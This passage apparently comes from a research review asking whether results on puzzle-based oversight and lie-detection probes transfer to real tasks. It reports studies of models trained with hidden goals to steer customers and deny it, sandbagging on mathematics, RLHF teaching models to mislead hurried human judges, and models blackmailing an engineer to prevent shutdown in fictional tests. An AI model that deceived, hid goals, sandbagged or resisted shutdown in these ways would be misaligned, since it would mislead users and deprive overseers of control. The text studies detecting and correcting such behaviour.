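A program that plants errors by rule might swap two letters, cite the wrong line or replace a conclusion, but it must then check that the edit introduced an error. Replacing ¬(A ⇔ C) on line 6 of the example with A ⇔ ¬C changes nothing, because the two formulas mean the same thing. Deleting line 5 may not matter, since line 6 still follows from lines 1, 2 and 4 in one larger step. Whether a skipped step counts as an error depends on the rules. ProofGrid includes one language that requires a named rule for every step and another that accepts any step that follows logically.

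Another model can plant more varied and natural errors than a program that follows fixed rules, but its description of what it changed is less reliable. Even researchers can mistake a valid proof for a broken one. Ulusan and colleagues print a proof that n + 0 = n as an example of one that fails, but its last line calls Lean's tool for linear arithmetic. That tool should be able to prove something so simple, so the proof is probably valid. The example seems to be only an illustration, and the Lean checker would have kept a proof like it out of the benchmark.

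Without such a checker, bad labels can make a grader's false-acceptance rate look higher than it is. Suppose a model tries to plant errors in 300 correct proofs but leaves 15 of them valid. A perfect grader would accept those 15 and appear to have a false-acceptance rate of 5%. The same problem arises when researchers plant errors in research papers. With generated proofs, the experimenter can plant the error in the formal version, have a solver confirm which line fails first, and then translate the proof into English. Someone still has to check that the translation hasn't repaired the error or added another.

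## Whether the results hold where there is no answer key

People mostly need to judge explanations for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a treatment will help or whether an experiment supports a theory. Experimenters can't repeat the puzzle measurements on these questions, because nobody could say which of the overseer's verdicts were right. The nearest substitute is to use tasks that are less and less like the puzzles, but still have a key hidden from the overseer, and check which results still hold.

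### Four kinds of transfer

A mechanism, a ranking of methods, a trained detector or overseer, and an error rate might each carry over from puzzles to another setting, but each needs its own evidence.

| What might carry over | Example from puzzles and proofs | Evidence needed in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism | Overseers accept more false answers when refuting them takes more clues | Changing the same cause, and nothing else, has the same kind of effect |
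| A ranking of methods | Checking each step catches more planted errors than grading the whole proof | Several methods finish in the same order on several new tasks |
| A trained detector or overseer | A probe tells lies from honest mistakes about islanders | The same probe works on new examples without retraining |
| An error rate | Models accept 48% of the false answers that are hardest to refute | A random sample of the explanations the overseer will meet, with reliable labels |

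A mechanism found in puzzles can also operate in a new setting, even if every measured number differs. To show that it does, researchers must vary the suspected cause in the new setting and hold everything else fixed. For example, to test whether overseers accept faulty code more often when its bugs are harder to find, researchers could plant some bugs that are visible in a single line and others that appear only when the reader considers several functions together. They could then compare how often overseers accept each kind of program.

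Comparing only two methods is a weak test of whether a ranking holds on a new task, because they will finish in the same order half the time by chance. The chance falls to one in six with three methods and one in 120 with five. Existing results suggest caution about assuming that rankings will hold. Debate helped some overseers with code and grid puzzles but did worse than two independent explanations on expert-level exam questions, though the overseers and the rules also differed. Checking each step of a proof lost its advantage when the errors were the solver's own.

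To show that a detector trained on puzzles works in a new setting, researchers have to test it there unchanged. If they train a second probe on examples from the new setting and it succeeds, they learn that the model's activations contain a usable signal there, but not that the puzzle probe would have found it. The alarm threshold has to stay fixed too, because choosing a better one would require labeled examples, which a setting without an answer key lacks.

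An error rate is the hardest to transfer, because it depends on the mixture of claims the overseer meets:

overall false-acceptance rate = sum over difficulty levels of (share of false claims at that level × acceptance rate at that level)

In the zebra puzzles of Yang and colleagues, models accepted 6.4% of the false answers that one clue could refute and 48.0% of those that took 12 or 16 clues. If 90% of the false claims in another field were as easy to refute as the first group and 10% were as hard as the second, these rates would give an overall acceptance rate of 10.6%. With equal shares, it would be 27.2%. Nobody knows the shares for medical advice, and it isn't clear how to measure them, because the number of clues needed to refute a claim is defined only when the list of clues is complete. *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI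 graders miss planted errors more often in research papers than in olympiad proofs.

### How other questions differ from puzzles

A puzzle's text contains every fact the overseer needs. To reject the claim that A is a knight, the overseer only has to combine three statements. Outside puzzles, the overseer may lack a fact that it cannot deduce. A patient reading a model's advice, for example, may not know that two drugs interact. An explainer can therefore deceive by withholding a fact or inventing one. However, the overseer may also already know something about the subject, an advantage that puzzles remove.

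A false-acceptance rate has a clear meaning for puzzles, which have one right answer, but not for the many questions that have several defensible answers or none that anyone can establish. In Yang and colleagues' study, the rate at which models endorsed the user's answer ranged from 8.0% on unknown quantities to 77.0% on personal choices, so the lack of an answer key doesn't consistently raise or lower acceptance.

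A puzzle word such as "knave" means the same thing in every line, but a word such as "safe" in an ordinary argument may not. An explainer might argue that a treatment is safe because nobody died in the trial, and that patients on a safe treatment need no monitoring. Each claim is reasonable on some reading of "safe", but no single reading supports both. A solver can't find this error until someone has chosen a meaning for the word.

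A model may also recognize a logic puzzle as a test, or treat it as a game in which misleading people is harmless. Either could make its behavior on puzzles a poor guide to its behavior on real tasks. Behavior can depend heavily on the setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers who asked about renting chips toward a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. With free customers, it behaved like the original model, so a test in that setting would have missed the steering. Their probe separated the false denials from honest ones almost perfectly in the enterprise setting (an AUROC of 0.997), but flagged only 2% of the same denials in the free setting. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it is talking to free customers.

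### Lie detectors in new settings

Researchers have tested transfer more directly for lie detectors than for anything else. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 200 simple factual statements and tested them on ten datasets of richer deception. In two other studies, von Klinski and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on simple or artificial material and tested them on other material.

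| Study and probe | Training set | New setting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues, standard probe | Simple facts, with instructions to be honest or deceptive | Ten deception datasets | 0.689 on average, from 0.374 to 0.984 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, Did-You-Lie probe | Honest and deceptive answers about cities | Role-play, first with different prompts for true and false answers, then with the same prompt | Fell from 0.901 to 0.328 |
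| von Klinski and colleagues, their own probe | Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | The same two tests | 0.980 and 0.976 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources | Agents secretly pursuing a second task | Up to 0.987 |

Natarajan and colleagues used the same statement for the honest and deceptive classes. For example, Gemma 2 9B would begin "The blue whale is the..." once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe read the activations before the sentence ended, so it couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

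The probe trained on simple facts did worst on a dataset where models lied under pressure about facts they knew. When the researchers instead trained probes on each test dataset, nine of the ten scored at least 0.993. Some of those probes may have relied on shortcuts within a dataset, but the results suggest that the activations contained a strong signal that the first probe mostly missed.

The researchers then varied the instructions to cover 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721, only slightly above the standard one. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because they chose each probe by its results on that same dataset. In a fairer test, where they knew the type of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types.

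The most useful finding for puzzle experiments may come from a comparison of 2,000 probes, in which the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. If the same is true of lies about puzzles, adding a new puzzle family to a probe's training set will help less than varying how and why the explainer deceives.

#### Role-play and hidden shortcuts

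Von Klinski and colleagues asked models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easier test, false answers always followed a prompt describing the character and true answers followed the usual assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by recognizing the prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's prompt, and several probes fell below chance.

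The ranking of the probes also changed. Among the earlier probes, the one that scored best on the easier test came fourth on the harder one, so an experimenter who had relied on the easier test to pick a probe would have chosen poorly.

Simple training material can be enough if it separates truth from obedience. The researchers' own probe, trained on such material, scored at least 0.900 on both tests across three models. But removing known shortcuts one at a time may not be enough. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for known shortcuts almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 on the harder role-play test.

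It is debatable whether a model that plays a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who wants a detector to ignore harmless role-play could consider some of these failures correct.

#### A case where transfer worked

Hollinsworth and colleagues report the most encouraging results. Half of their training transcripts contain a falsehood. Nearly all of these falsehoods contradict a well-known fact or one given earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label the transcripts without checking what the model believed. An explainer tells the same kind of falsehood when its prompt contains the answer key and it argues for a different answer. The researchers then tested whether their probes could detect lies that can be identified only by checking what the model believes.

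In one test, researchers kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint toward another answer. The best probes scored near the maximum on most models and did worst on the smallest ones. In another test, on politically sensitive questions, all the probes scored at least 0.98 on every Chinese model except the smallest. This suggests that a probe trained on lies about a supplied answer key might also detect lies about answers the explainer worked out itself.

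The probe's weakest score, 0.63 on the model trained to underperform on mathematics, rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't otherwise believe it had the hidden goal. They may be right, but a researcher could explain away almost any missed lie this way, so the explanation needs a separate check of what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed its belief, but what the model believed in a different conversation is still open to dispute.

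On the eight models with hidden goals, the probes did no better than a much simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had responded truthfully and measure how strongly it leaned toward admitting a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probes.

Performance on the agents kept improving as the researchers added training transcripts, up to about 153,000. A training set made only of puzzles would be much narrower than these 28 sources, so it would probably transfer less well.

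#### Trained overseers

The evidence on overseers comes from transfer between more similar tasks. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trained a model to judge translations of English into formal logic, then tested it on six other logic datasets. The model scored 0.961 on data like its training data and between 0.642 and 0.964 on the other datasets. An overseer trained in a more usual way, on whether the final result was right, scored 0.762 on data like its training data and no more than 0.577 on the others. *VeriBound* (2026) describes an earlier project, FOVER, that trained overseers on formally checked steps and also saw improvements carry over between tasks.

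The training method therefore seems to affect how well an overseer transfers. But all six datasets in the logic study concern formal logic, where a solver or similar program confirmed which translations were wrong. The study doesn't show whether the overseer would notice a misleading use of the word "safe".

### Explanations of news, long texts and programs

If deceptive explanations work the same way outside puzzles, a false explanation should persuade people there more than a false claim alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, tested this on 1,192 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an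 explanation written by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to complete "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...".

A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the false verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the effect of the verdict by a little under half. Because the study measured the verdict's effect separately, this is good evidence that explanations can mislead people outside puzzles.

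The study's other main finding, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, has weaker support. The researchers measured how far each rating moved, and someone who already thinks a headline is false can move further when the AI disagrees than when it agrees. If people began with mostly correct views, deceptive explanations would have had more room to change their minds. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

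Explanations whose conclusions didn't follow from their premises were less effective at making people believe false headlines. For true headlines, the estimated effect was about as large but wasn't statistically significant. This gives some hope that skill at checking logic helps outside puzzles, though people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected.

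One of the printed examples shows how an answer key can be wrong outside puzzles. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash. Flight recorders are orange. This item doesn't affect the results above, which concern headlines, but a participant who believed the orange explanation would have counted as deceived. The study also didn't check whether GPT-3 believed what it argued, so "deceptive" here means only that GPT-3 argued for the verdict the researchers had marked as wrong.

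#### Training for human approval

Danry and colleagues prompted the model to argue for false verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), is an early study of what happens without such a prompt. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model to predict their approval.

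Wen and colleagues trained two small models in this way. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, and people had three minutes to decide whether its answer was right. They could see the passage, but most people would need much longer than three minutes to read all of it. The other wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
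|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed after training, but their arguments about passages became more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the person wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the person's tests.

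In a later post on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the cause of these increases. They examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general argument that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

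The human judgments still show that people with little time can accept far more wrong answers from one model than from another that is about equally accurate. They don't establish that ordinary RLHF produces the worse model. An experimenter could use puzzles to study whether it does, first testing the code with a deliberately useless reward and then rewarding an explainer for an overseer's approval, as in the prover-verifier games.

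Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, which scored 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs after a trigger, but close to chance on their own programming model. They conclude that methods that detect deliberately induced deception may fail on deception that arises by accident. But they didn't check whether their model believed its programs were wrong. If it was making honest mistakes, a lie detector should find nothing. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by first asking the model, in a neutral conversation, whether each program works.

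### What training on generated tasks changes

Training on generated tasks can improve reasoning well beyond those tasks. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 418 programs, each of which generates a type of reasoning problem and checks the answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 16,000 of these problems, rewarding only correct answers in the right format.

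| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| Big-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The researchers had taken some of their topics from Big-Bench Hard, so the gains in mathematics are better evidence of transfer. They also found that using more types of problem improved results even when the total number of problems stayed the same. This gives an experimenter training an overseer another reason to add new puzzle families rather than more puzzles from the same family.

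All four tests score the final answer, so they don't measure honesty. Better reasoning might make a model a better overseer, but also better at finding false answers that are hard to refute. The tests also don't show whether training a model to explain puzzles honestly would make it more honest elsewhere.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models sometimes misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this.

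Training on about 10,000 generated dilemmas similar to the test, with responses in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misbehavior on the test from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't improve the model's results on separate automated audits.

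A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, worked better. Three million tokens of this advice improved results on the test as much as the 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehavior rose to 19%.

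If a developer trained a model on thousands of zebra puzzles to stop it from writing deceptive explanations, the model might stop misleading people about zebra puzzles but still mislead them about the code it writes. It would then do well on the puzzle test even though its behavior hadn't changed where it mattered. To avoid this, the developer could keep some test tasks out of training and choose ones that differ from the training puzzles in more than the names and numbers.

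These experiments show that a low rate on tasks like those in training is weak evidence of a low rate on other tasks. They tested choices in fictional stories rather than explanations, so they don't show that honesty training on puzzles would fail.

### A ladder of tasks

Researchers can look for where a puzzle result stops holding by testing it on tasks that are progressively less like puzzles.

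| Task | Where the answer key comes from | What the task adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | The construction or a solver | The starting point |
| Proofs | A proof checker or expert markers | Longer arguments, with one bad step among many good ones |
| Modeled environments | A program that computes the outcome of every choice | Chance, and actions whose effects come later |
| Code | Tests that the overseer can't see | Too much material to check, and a key that may miss some errors |
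| Questions about a hidden document | Careful readers of the document | Facts that the overseer lacks, and wording that needs interpretation |
| Expert questions resolved later | Events or research results | An answer that nobody knows at the time |

#### Modeled environments

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) use small environments such as a slippery grid, a river crossing and a water-measuring puzzle. A program called a model checker examines every possible state and computes the exact chance of reaching the goal after each action. The researchers then ask a language model which action is best, which of two states is safer, or whether the goal is still reachable.

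An explanation in such an environment can be deceptive even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a robot can take a short route with two icy steps, each with a 10% chance of sliding into a hole, or a longer route with no holes. The short route succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the longer one always succeeds. An explainer could recommend the short route by correctly saying that it has fewer steps and not mentioning the holes.

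Across seven environments, a reasoning model passed 85% of Gross and Spieker's tests, a medium-sized model passed 70%, and a model with one billion parameters did worse than guessing. Gross and Spieker argue that these results indicate how far to trust the same models' explanations where there is no answer key, but they didn't test this. Their questions cover the facts an explanation would depend on, not the explanation itself. A model must get these facts right to explain a decision reliably, but it could still mislead after doing so.

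#### Hidden documents and later answers

In a hidden-document test, the explainer can read a text that the overseer can't, which puts the overseer in the position of someone who depends on a model for facts. The experimenter has to decide whether the explainer may quote the document and whether the overseer can check the quotations. If the overseer can't check them, the explainer can make them up, and the overseer's failure would show only that it had no means of checking.

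No model can have memorized the answer to a question that is still open, such as whether a drug trial will succeed. But a wrong answer no longer means that anything was wrong with the explanation. If an explainer accurately gives each of 100 trials a 70% chance of success, about 30 of its sincere predictions will be wrong. The experimenter therefore has to record the explainer's odds in a neutral conversation beforehand. If the explainer gave a trial a 20% chance of success in that conversation, a later argument that the trial will succeed would count as deceptive, even if the trial did succeed.

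#### Changing one thing at a time

To test transfer properly, the experimenter should fix the probe, its threshold and the expected ranking of methods on the puzzles before trying the next task. Using the same explainer and overseer throughout makes the results easier to compare. Even then, if a probe fails on code, the experimenter won't know why, because code differs from proofs in several ways.

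Modified puzzles can help, since they keep the answer key and can introduce each difference separately:

- **Missing facts.** The explainer sees every clue of a zebra puzzle, but the overseer's copy lacks one clue that it needs to refute the false answer.
- **More than one answer.** The experimenter removes a clue so that two solutions fit, and the overseer has to decide whether a claim is certain, possible or impossible.
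- **Ambiguous words.** One clue says that two houses are "near" each other, and a solver computes the answer for each reasonable meaning.
- **Disguise.** The same clues appear as a staff schedule in an office conversation, so that the explainer is less likely to treat the task as a test.

If a lie detector works on the ordinary puzzle but fails on the schedule, the failure can't come from the logic, because the two tasks have the same logical structure. It might come from the wording, the office setting, or the model no longer recognizing that it is being tested. The experimenter could separate these causes by also presenting the schedule openly as a test.

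### The case for and against relying on puzzles

The best reason to rely on puzzle results is that a failure on puzzles can refute a general claim. If a probe is said to detect lies, but on simple arithmetic it detects only disobedience, the claim is false however well the probe does elsewhere. A success proves less, because the puzzles may lack a feature that would make the probe fail in other settings.

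Realistic data can also be worse than artificial data. Danry and colleagues' black box had the wrong label, and models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs that their lies supposedly contradict. We may learn more about the mechanism from a clear result on an artificial task than from an ambiguous result on a realistic one.

An overseer that misses false claims when every fact is on the page won't necessarily do worse when facts are missing. In Yang and colleagues' study, models accepted about half of the hardest false puzzle answers. When a larger model defended wrong answers to difficult science questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted fewer than a tenth of them. The models and procedures differed, so the comparison doesn't show which task is harder. But an overseer can use what it already knows about chemistry to reject a false chemistry claim, and it has no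 comparable knowledge of a new puzzle.

The strongest objection to relying on puzzles is that the explainer and its audience may use different skills outside puzzles. An explainer can mislead on a puzzle by leaving out a check, whereas in medicine it can invent a study, and practice at combining clues does little to protect the audience against that.

The weight to give puzzle results therefore depends on the job. Checking a large timetable against written rules is close to solving a zebra puzzle, and the same mechanism probably operates in both. Judging medical advice is much less like solving one. A hospital that wanted an AI overseer to judge medical advice would learn more from testing it on 300 wrong medical answers than on 3,000 wrong puzzle answers. The larger sample would give a tighter upper bound on the overseer's false-acceptance rate, but only for puzzles.
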